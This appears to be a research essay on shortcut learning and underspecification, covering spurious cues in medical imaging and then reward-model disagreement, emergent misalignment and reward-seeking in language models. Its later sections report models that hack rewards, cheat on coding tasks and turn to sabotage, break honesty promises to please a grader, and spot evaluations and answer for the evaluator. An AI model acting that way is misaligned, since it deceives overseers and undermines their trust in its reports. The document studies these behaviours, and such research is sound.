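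The source of the benefit matters more for MIRI's problem. Some researchers had found that retraining the last layer helped even without group labels, which seemed to offer a way to fix a shortcut without identifying it. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced this gain mainly to better balance between the groups. When the retraining set was as imbalanced as the original data, the new layer did no better than the old one. Methods that seemed to need no group labels worked by balancing the groups indirectly, for example by giving more weight to pictures the first network misclassified. The information that separates bird from background has to come from pictures in which the two cues point to different labels. Without such pictures, the network may encode both cues, but the data don't determine which one the last layer should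 use.

### Planted cues and pretrained models since 2025

Most of these experiments used older networks. Current vision models train on far more varied pictures, often together with text, which could remove many shortcuts. There is less recent evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) repeated the test of texture against shape on small images and found that standard vision encoders still mostly followed texture, while encoders that also learned from language moved markedly towards shape. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) still uses Waterbirds to test ways of making CLIP, a widely used model trained on pictures and captions, less sensitive to backgrounds. In its experiments, the background matches the bird in either 95% or all of the training pictures.

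Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, have also made errors because of cues that nobody planted. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) started from errors that OpenAI's GPT-4o made on real pictures. People and models picked out the errors that seemed to come from spurious cues, and the researchers checked them with artificial variants of each picture. This gave 124 kinds of spurious cue and 1,364 multiple-choice questions. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. The questions came from one model's mistakes, so this figure is weak evidence of how often such errors occur in ordinary use, and stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. Fine-tuning on artificial examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement carried over to kinds of cue not in the fine-tuning data. A model can apparently learn to depend less on shortcuts in general, at least when someone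 has first collected a varied set of them.

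## Shortcuts found in medical imaging systems

In medical imaging, spurious cues enter the data through routine hospital work and someone has to notice them afterwards, whereas Shah and colleagues chose their digits and vehicles before training. The best-documented cases involve pneumonia, COVID-19, collapsed lungs and skin cancer, and in all four there is good evidence that models relied on something other than the disease. It is harder to establish whether the data were ambiguous, meaning that a model could have scored as well without the cue, or whether there was structural conflict, meaning that the best score required the cue.

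### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

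A model trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana. The 0.931 was misleading, because the same model scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. It did better on the combined group because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

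A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but hiding it would not have kept the network from identifying the hospital. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average.

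This is a case of structural conflict. Suppose a certain shadow on the lung is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it, at both hospitals. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of pneumonia are about 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH. The shadow multiplies both odds by ten, so a patient who has it has about an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 11% at the NIH. A model that ignored the hospital would give these two patients the same score, and so would rank the mixed group less well. Part of the difference in rates comes from labelling, since Mount Sinai's labels counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. But the model is evaluated against those labels, so recognising the hospital still improves its measured performance.

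Zech and colleagues tested the explanation by building five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
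| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the models did at the two training hospitals and the worse they did in Indiana. The Indiana figures have a margin of error of about 0.09 either way because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The gain at the training hospitals is much clearer, and a model that used only the lungs probably could not have matched it.

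### COVID-19 models trained on two separate collections

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what the networks learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). The 408 positive images came from an online collection gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from the NIH. Every consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis.

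The networks did very well on held-out images from these collections but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap remained when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

To find the cause, they used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps often highlighted the markers that show the patient's left or right side. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds, because patients were positioned differently in the two collections.

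The images also contained real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to make negative images look positive and vice versa, and these networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs as well as the markers and borders. If every positive image had shown clear signs of COVID-19, a rule based on the lungs could have matched one based on the source, and the data would have been ambiguous. The first collection may have come close to this, since published images tend to show visible disease. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. A rule based on the lungs would miss those patients, so training on the Spanish data probably involved some structural conflict.

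Testing at a new hospital doesn't reveal every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both data sets, and differences in positioning were also present in both. Some of the performance the networks retained in Spain may therefore have come from shortcuts.

### Collapsed lungs and the drains that treat them

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung with air trapped between it and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain.

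The network's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, with 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. Untreated patients are in much more danger, so they are the most important ones for a diagnostic model to detect.

Pneumothorax cases without a drain might be harder to see. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a hip-fracture network that detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones, so a gap between subgroups doesn't by itself prove that a model uses a shortcut. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence of a shortcut. In two data sets, models gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. Because the shortcut raised the models' confidence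 here, low confidence is not a reliable way to detect shortcuts.

Researchers disagree about how to classify this case. D'Amour and colleagues cite it as an example of structural conflict, because a drain records a doctor's diagnosis. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the same drains to introduce the problem of underspecified data. Structural conflict seems more likely here, meaning that a model would score higher by using the drain, since a doctor may have diagnosed the pneumothorax from an earlier scan or the patient's symptoms. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) also notes that the NIH labels come from radiology reports and that nobody checked them image by image. A drain could therefore help predict the label even when the collapse is hard to see. But none of these studies measured how well a model could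 score without using the drain.

### Surgical ink on skin lesions

The ink case provides the clearest evidence that a cue changed a model's answers. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested a melanoma-detection network approved for sale in Europe. They photographed 130 lesions before and after marking the skin with surgical ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked pictures. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

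| Version of the picture | Melanomas detected, of 23 | Benign moles wrongly flagged, of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The lesions were the same each time, so differences between patients can't explain the result. The AUC fell much less than false alarms rose because the network still ranked most melanomas above most moles. The ink did, however, raise many moles' scores above the fixed threshold for a warning.

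Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network learned the association because ink was common in its training pictures of melanomas, but their experiment didn't test this. Scale bars can have a similar effect. In a later study by Winkler's group, reported by Physician's Weekly, adding them to the pictures made a melanoma network mistake many more benign lesions for melanomas. With four scale bars, it correctly classified between 0% and 43.9% of benign lesions, depending on the type.

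D'Amour and colleagues treat ink as structural conflict because it conveys the doctor's extra knowledge. Rulers can convey it too. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on fairer skin diagnosis, points out that doctors measure the lesions that worry them. But the results on cropped pictures weaken the argument a little. If a network can reach an AUC of 0.993 from the lesion alone, the doctor's extra knowledge may add very little, and the training data could be close to ambiguous. This remains a guess, because there were only 23 melanomas and there is no evidence that the training lesions were equally easy to classify.

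### How to tell ambiguity from structural conflict

Let X be the medically relevant content of an image, C the cue and Y the label. If P(Y | X, C) = P(Y | X), the cue adds no information beyond the relevant content, and the best model without it scores as well as the best model with it. If the cue changes these probabilities and so improves predictions, there is structural conflict. Whether the cue helps can vary between patients. For example, a chest drain may add nothing when a collapsed lung is obvious on the image but a great deal when it is barely visible.

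Case reports seldom show whether a model had to rely on a shortcut, because they usually start with a finished model. Adding ink to an image or testing at another hospital can show only that the model does rely on a cue. To learn whether it had to, researchers need to train a second model that can't use the cue and compare the two models' scores on the original held-out patients. D'Amour and colleagues did something similar when they removed the time stamp from kidney records. To run this test for chest drains, researchers would have to erase the tube from every training and test image without damaging the lung behind it. Removing the cues that identify a hospital would mean altering most of the picture.

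An equal score would establish ambiguity. A lower score would be harder to interpret, because the second model might have failed to learn a sound rule that the data support, or the editing might have removed useful detail. Researchers should therefore try several training methods before attributing the lower score to structural conflict. Retraining with new seeds can also help, though agreement between the retrained models would not be conclusive.

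The breast-cancer images in Camelyon17 are a better medical example of ambiguity than any of these four. Among models that were equally accurate on the original data, some kept their accuracy at a new hospital and others failed there. Good performance on the original data evidently did not require whatever made those models fail.

### Recent audits and current requirements

Audits of commercial products often measure performance without identifying the cues the products use. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (2026) compared a product's outputs with CT scans at hospitals in two countries. The product did best on conspicuous findings such as pneumothorax and fractures, and its performance varied between hospitals. That variation is a good reason to test the product locally, but a shortcut is only one possible cause of it.

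Tubes still cause false alarms in pneumothorax detectors. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* (2025) lists them among the common causes, along with skin folds and rib edges. All of these can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, so such errors do not necessarily mean that a detector has learned to associate treatment with disease.

Methods for finding out which features a model uses can be wrong. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) evaluated several on 16 networks trained to recognise known skin features, such as pigmentation. One method uses a generative model to strengthen a single feature in a picture and records how the network's output changes. It identified the right feature in all 16 networks, while a widely used method that examines internal activations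 did so in 11. But the editing method also found significant effects in networks trained on shuffled labels, which had no real pattern to learn. Its edits were also imprecise, and the one meant to increase pigmentation increased a different feature, a blue-white veil, even more. That edit raised the melanoma score of all 21 research classifiers trained on two large collections, but this doesn't prove that they all relied on pigmentation.

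D'Amour and colleagues report that some reporting standards for medical AI already required tests on shifted data by 2020. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) says that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidelines call for detailed information on performance measures and how they protect patients. A developer could meet both demands without testing for a particular spurious cue. In July 2026, ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* reported that Johns Hopkins University and the FDA had developed a tool that searches training data for misleading correlations. The tool could reveal a risk before training, though finding a correlation doesn't show that a model will use it.

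Testing remains limited. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* (2026) that only three of 1,357 authorised devices had been tested for whether they improved patients' health. A review described in Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* found that reports on commercial products had not become more likely to give performance by demographic group. Even those demographic figures would not have exposed the drain problem, because detecting it requires comparing treated and untreated patients.

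### Who notices the cue

These cases can't show how often medical systems rely on shortcuts. Researchers choose to examine models they already suspect, and a striking failure is easier to publish than an audit that finds nothing. The FDA had cleared 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, 1,094 of them in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Of the four main cases here, only the ink study tested an approved product.

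Finding the cues also depended mostly on people. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish X-rays taken in the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues learned why only when they looked through the images and saw that the emergency department's scanners stored them with black and white reversed. Neither the pneumonia models nor the pneumothorax models flagged for human review whether a scanner or a drain should count as evidence of disease.

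Software can do part of the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal features, without using any information about drains. In the group with many errors, 17% of cases had a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few errors. A radiologist would quickly notice that difference. However, the same method failed to separate the important subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that subtle changes in how a hospital takes its images may not trigger detectors of unusual inputs.

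Language models could take over some of the inspection. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a language model to rate how likely a feature is to be spurious, based on the five X-rays that most strongly activate it. The model's instructions name drains, wires, image borders and other suspected shortcuts, so people have already identified much of what it is looking for.

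Some cues may be invisible to people. Researchers led by a team at Dartmouth Health trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks were highly accurate, according to NYU, although a knee contains no medical evidence of either habit. The shortcut was exposed because the labels were absurd, but a radiologist might have had no reason to suspect one if the label had been a plausible disease.

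## Experiments on language models and reward models

Hospital X-rays come with a diagnosis, but there is no such label for how a chatbot should behave, so developers convey what they want indirectly. They first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on sample answers, people's choices between pairs of answers, or scores. Each of these kinds of data can fit several ideas of good behaviour.

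Bad behaviour after this training can have different causes. The choice of rule may be arbitrary, if two rules scored equally well and the random seed determined which one the model learned. It may be systematic, if every run learns the same unwanted rule although the intended one would have scored as well. Or the training signal may have been wrong, so that the unwanted behaviour scored higher. A wrong signal resembles the structural conflict in the chest-drain case, and even a perfect ambiguity detector could miss it because the data clearly favour the wrong rule.

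### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

People can't judge millions of answers, so developers train a *reward model* to predict their judgements. People first compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The reward model r then learns to give each answer y to a prompt x a score that fits these preferences, under the rule

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

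where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. Developers then use the scores to improve the answers of another language model, called the policy.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether reward models trained on the same preference data give the same scores. Jacob Eisenstein, Alexander D'Amour and Katherine Heller had also worked on the 2020 underspecification paper. The team pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each combination of three model sizes and three tasks. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and writing news summaries that the source article supports. For the news task, the reward models learned from individually labelled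 examples instead of comparisons.

The table gives average accuracy in per cent on held-out examples, with the standard deviation across the 25 models in brackets.

| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful dialogue | Factual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 (0.3) | 66.7 (0.7) | 86.7 (0.9) |
| 770 million | 69.3 (0.7) | 68.5 (0.4) | 88.3 (1.2) |
| 3 billion | 71.4 (0.8) | 69.2 (0.6) | 91.3 (0.5) |

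These figures would give an engineer little reason to prefer one seed to another. But training the policy to score well causes a distribution shift, because the reward model then has to score answers unlike those in its training data.

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*, in which the policy generates n answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Eisenstein and colleagues scored each selected answer with the other reward models. All of them gave it a lower score than the selecting model had, which is partly a selection effect, since the highest of many imperfect scores is likely to be too high. More tellingly, models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model scored its selections higher than models from other runs did, so models from one run apparently share some of their errors. This gap remained at 3 billion parameters.

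When choosing among 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time, at every model size and for both Reddit summaries and dialogue. This figure overstates the problem, because several of the 16 answers may be almost equally good, and then a tiny difference in score changes the pick without doing harm. Accuracy of about 70% also allows frequent disagreement on ordinary data, since two models that are each right on 71% of comparisons could disagree on as many as 58% of them.

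Reinforcement learning gives better evidence that the shift itself matters. Here the policy π learns to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π‖π₀),

where the KL term measures how far π has moved from its starting point π₀, and λ sets the penalty for moving. During training on Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers and checked whether pairs of reward models ranked them alike. Agreement fell as training went on. It fell most when λ was small, which let the policy move further, and it was lower between models from different pretraining runs.

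The preference data can't explain this arbitrary choice, because every model for a given task had the same data. The pretraining seed strongly affected which unfamiliar answers scored well. The seed also determined which sample of the pretraining text each copy saw, so the copies differed in slightly more than their starting weights.

### Averaging the scores

If reward models make different errors, combining their scores should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues tried this with groups of five models, using the mean, median, minimum, or mean minus the standard deviation of the scores. The last method penalises answers that the models disagree about.

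The researchers first had to remove an ambiguity in the scores. The formula for preferences uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction. This is harmless for a single model, but the minimum or median of five models' scores is meaningless if each model's scores are shifted by a different amount. They therefore added a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

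Averaging the scores of several reward models improved the selection of answers. On Reddit summaries, the answer that a single 3-billion-parameter reward model scored highest among many beat the policy's ordinary answer 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with the mean score of five models that had different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90% with the mean score of five that had different pretraining seeds. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, which might have had the same errors, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen those data. Its judgments also favoured the ensembles over single models. In dialogue, however, they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble when choosing the best of 32 answers.

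During reinforcement learning, the score from the larger reward model sometimes fell while the score used in training kept rising. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward. It was most common with single reward models and least common with groups of reward models from different pretraining runs, where it appeared only at the smallest size. PaLM 2 detected more of it than the larger reward model did, which suggests that a judge trained on the same preferences can miss the same errors.

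Some errors persisted when the reward models were combined because the models shared them. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so the preferences gave no reason to favour lists. After reinforcement learning with any of three of the five reward models, or with all five combined, about half of all answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries with a little more copying, but the summaries they compared were much shorter than the ones the policy ended up writing.

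The lists are the clearest example of a systematic choice, though not a universal choice, since two of the five reward models did not push the policy as far. The long summaries are a borderline case because the data contained a weak preference for length and almost no information about summaries twice as long, yet every reward model extended the preference in the same way.

On the news task, summaries became shorter and lost many of their numbers. The reward signal itself seems to have been wrong, because it measured only whether the article supported the summary. A short, vague summary is easy to support, so even five perfect judges of factual support would have rewarded it.

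Eisenstein and colleagues explain the shared errors by noting that ensembles tend to disagree near a decision boundary but to underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data, which is where reinforcement learning pushes a policy. A learner that asked people only about cases where its reward models disagreed would therefore ask about borderline answers and might never ask whether half of all answers should be lists. This resembles Yudkowsky's example of the classifier that asks about grey pixels.

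### Learning a broad trait from one narrow fault

Fine-tuning on sample answers can also leave open how far a behaviour should extend. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave essentially no misaligned answers.

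At least two rules fit the training examples. One is to write insecure code when asked for code, and the other is to act maliciously towards people in general. Because the examples involve only code, they do not distinguish between the two rules.

A control experiment makes this reading more plausible. Betley and colleagues kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The answers then no longer implied that whoever wrote them meant harm, and fine-tuning on these examples did not produce the broad misalignment.

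The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and weaker or almost absent in some others. Even the affected models often gave ordinary answers. So training had made malicious answers more likely over a very wide range of questions, rather than replacing one consistent rule with another.

Later work suggests why the broad trait is so easy to learn. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect by training models, some with as few as half a billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), the same group tried to make a model give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. The model learned this only when they also penalised changes in its behaviour on other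 subjects. The broad solution fitted the training data better for a given size of change to the weights, and random disturbances to the weights damaged it less. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow model drifted towards the broad solution.

That is evidence of a systematic choice, like the simplicity bias in the experiment with digits and vehicles, but here a different kind of rule is simple. A language model has already learned from its pretraining text what malicious characters are like, so a small change to its weights can make it act like one. A rule that limits the malice to medicine is less simple because it also needs an exception for everything else.

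The same thing can happen without any harmful content. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, published in December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. In other conversations, it then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, for instance naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single detail identified him, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.

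A person shown only the list of bird names might guess that somebody wanted old bird names or the style of an old book. Few would think to ask whether it was supposed to be the 19th century. In these experiments, the learner adopts the second hypothesis that MIRI wanted a learner to find and misses the narrow one that people would consider obvious.

### Changing what the examples imply

The security-class control also suggests a remedy called *inoculation prompting*. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Because the instruction accounts for the trait in the examples, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it as a general habit.

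Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on such answers teaches both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English. The training answers were the same in both cases, but the added instruction accounted for their being in Spanish.

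MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, applied inoculation to a more serious problem. Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, and this generalized to other misaligned behaviour, including sabotage. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated but showed far less of the other misbehaviour. Training still wrongly rewarded cheating, but inoculation changed how the models generalized from cheating to other behaviour, which the reward had left undetermined.

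Inoculation is only a partial fix. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 finding by Dubiński and colleagues that inoculated models can still generalise in undesirable ways. The developer also has to know which trait to name. Someone who had not foreseen the 19th-century persona would not have written an instruction to account for it, so inoculation only helps with ambiguities that someone has already noticed.

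### Sixty runs with no stated criteria

The choice of persona can also depend on the seed. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small experiment with Qwen3.5-2B, a chat model with about 2 billion parameters. The model answered a prompt, often one about itself, then gave its own answer a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria to follow. Reinforcement learning then used that reward to train the model. There were 60 runs, 30 for each of two ways of asking for the reward, and all of them used the same prompts in the same order.

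The runs produced very different models. Some claimed human feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and others wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense or praised their own answers as perfect. The model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 before training, but afterwards its identities ranged from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China".

This is an extreme case of arbitrary choice, because a reward without criteria rules out almost nothing. Zhong calls the experiment mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices. Many trained models said that they had feelings or were conscious, but this result needs care because many had simply begun to answer "yes" to any question. The experiment provides little evidence about ordinary training, where the reward at least favours correct answers, but it does show how much variety one model can produce when the reward does not specify its character.

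### Serving the user or pleasing the grader

The hardest ambiguity to detect is about why a model does what it does. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers, for example by running tests on its code. A model can earn a high score by trying to do what the user wants, or by working out what the grader will reward and doing that. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, both motives lead to the same answer and the same score.

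Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second tendency *reward-seeking*. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. A model can get high rewards without reward-seeking in this sense, since it may have learned good habits without representing the idea of reward.

In CoinRun, a designer can move the coin to distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that heads for the end of the level. If a grader is always correct, adding training cases can't distinguish a model that tries to do the task well from one that tries to satisfy the grader, because a model that predicts the grader perfectly gets full marks on every case. If the grader makes mistakes, those cases distinguish the two, but the reward goes to the model that follows the grader.

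Højmark and colleagues change a model's beliefs about what its grader and its user want by training it further on invented news articles, memos, papers and transcripts. These documents describe what each party prefers but never how an AI system responds, so the model can't just imitate a described response. The researchers don't simply tell the model in the prompt that the two parties want different things, because they found that capable models may recognise this as a test and give the answer they think the evaluator is looking for, as GPT-5.5 did.

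Their early attempts, which used documents about one party at a time, failed. The researchers had trained one test model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned from the documents that European law favored a certain coding style, it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learned its grader's preferences might infer that users shared them.

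The final method sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and the users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. Let R₁ and R₂ be how often the first and second copies use style f. The measure of reward-seeking is

Δ = logit R₁ − logit R₂, with logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)).

Δ is positive if the model follows the grader, because it then uses f more in the first copy, and negative if it follows the users. Log-odds keep the measure sensitive when a style is already very common or very rare. To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. In a test on short coding tasks, the method identified the right party for each model.

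They then applied it to stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises its supervisor that it will be honest, then finds that it can finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The last column is calculated from the rounded percentages.

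| Stage of the run | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's behavior strongly matched what the grader rewarded. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. But the 87% rate is close to the rate before any documents, so the documents in which the grader rewarded finishing did not make the late version more dishonest. The change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, which made the late version much more honest. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because they all mention honesty often.

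The trend was similar for neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while its choices between other pairs of parties changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the settings they tested and can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party.

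They also measured gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before and after other researchers trained it to cheat for reward. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. Here the training signal was wrong by design, since cheating earned the reward.

The o3 result is harder to classify. If the graders had always been accurate, the reward would not have determined whether the model aimed to please the grader or serve the user, and training would have settled on one. But real graders have flaws, and wherever they accepted cheating, pleasing the grader would have earned more reward than serving the user. Part of the trend may therefore come from an incorrect reward signal. A single run also can't show whether another seed would have produced the same motive, so it can't establish that the choice was systematic.

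*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports a first attempt to reproduce the trend in another model. vigji applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in its training tasks and in many other ways, so this result doesn't refute the original finding, but it does count against treating reward-seeking as an automatic consequence of this kind of training.

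### Why more varied training might make it worse

In most of the earlier experiments, broader data helped. Moving the coin in a few levels taught agents to look for it, and balanced groups made bird classifiers rely on the bird. *Physics of RL*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, hypothesizes the opposite for reward-seeking, that more diverse reinforcement learning makes it more likely to emerge. Testing this requires a way to measure what training selects for. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for this purpose called Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

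Selection of this kind has a counterpart in evolutionary biology, where the Price equation relates a trait's spread to its correlation with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. Suppose that each training step makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to how far its reward lies above or below the average. The share p of answers with some trait then changes at a rate proportional to

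Cov(reward, trait) = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the average rewards of answers with and without the trait. The trait doesn't have to cause the reward. If confident answers happen to be correct more often, confidence will spread even though the grader checks only correctness. In a simple simulated policy, traits that correlated with reward rose and those that correlated negatively fell, although the reward function never mentioned them. This is systematic choice, since the direction depends on the correlation and not on the seed.

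If p is zero, the rate of change is zero too, so training cannot reinforce a trait that never appears. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar argument about motives. Reward can act only on motives the model tries out, so developers might influence which motives training reinforces by influencing which ones the model tries.

The effect of variety needs a further step, which *Physics of RL* works through in a toy model. Let p be the chance that a model reasons about its reward on a given task, a its average reward when it does, and b its average reward when it relies on ordinary skill. Its expected reward is

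J = pa + (1 − p)b.

Training raises p as long as a is greater than b. But ordinary skill, b, also improves with practice, and it gets nearly all the practice while p is small. In the toy model, p and both skills are S-shaped (sigmoid) functions of underlying variables that training adjusts. The gradient is proportional to p(1 − p)(a − b) for the variable behind p and to (1 − p)b(1 − b) for the variable behind b. With p = 0.001, a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, these are about 0.0003 and 0.25. If the two variables are equally easy to change, the one behind b changes more than 800 times as fast, so ordinary skill will probably catch up before reward-seeking has spread.

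With more environments, reward-seeking can win if reasoning about reward carries over fully from one environment to the next and ordinary skills don't carry over at all. With a thousand environments, the pushes on reward-seeking add up to about 0.3, while the push on each separate skill stays at 0.25. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win. In the simulations, this relationship was close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

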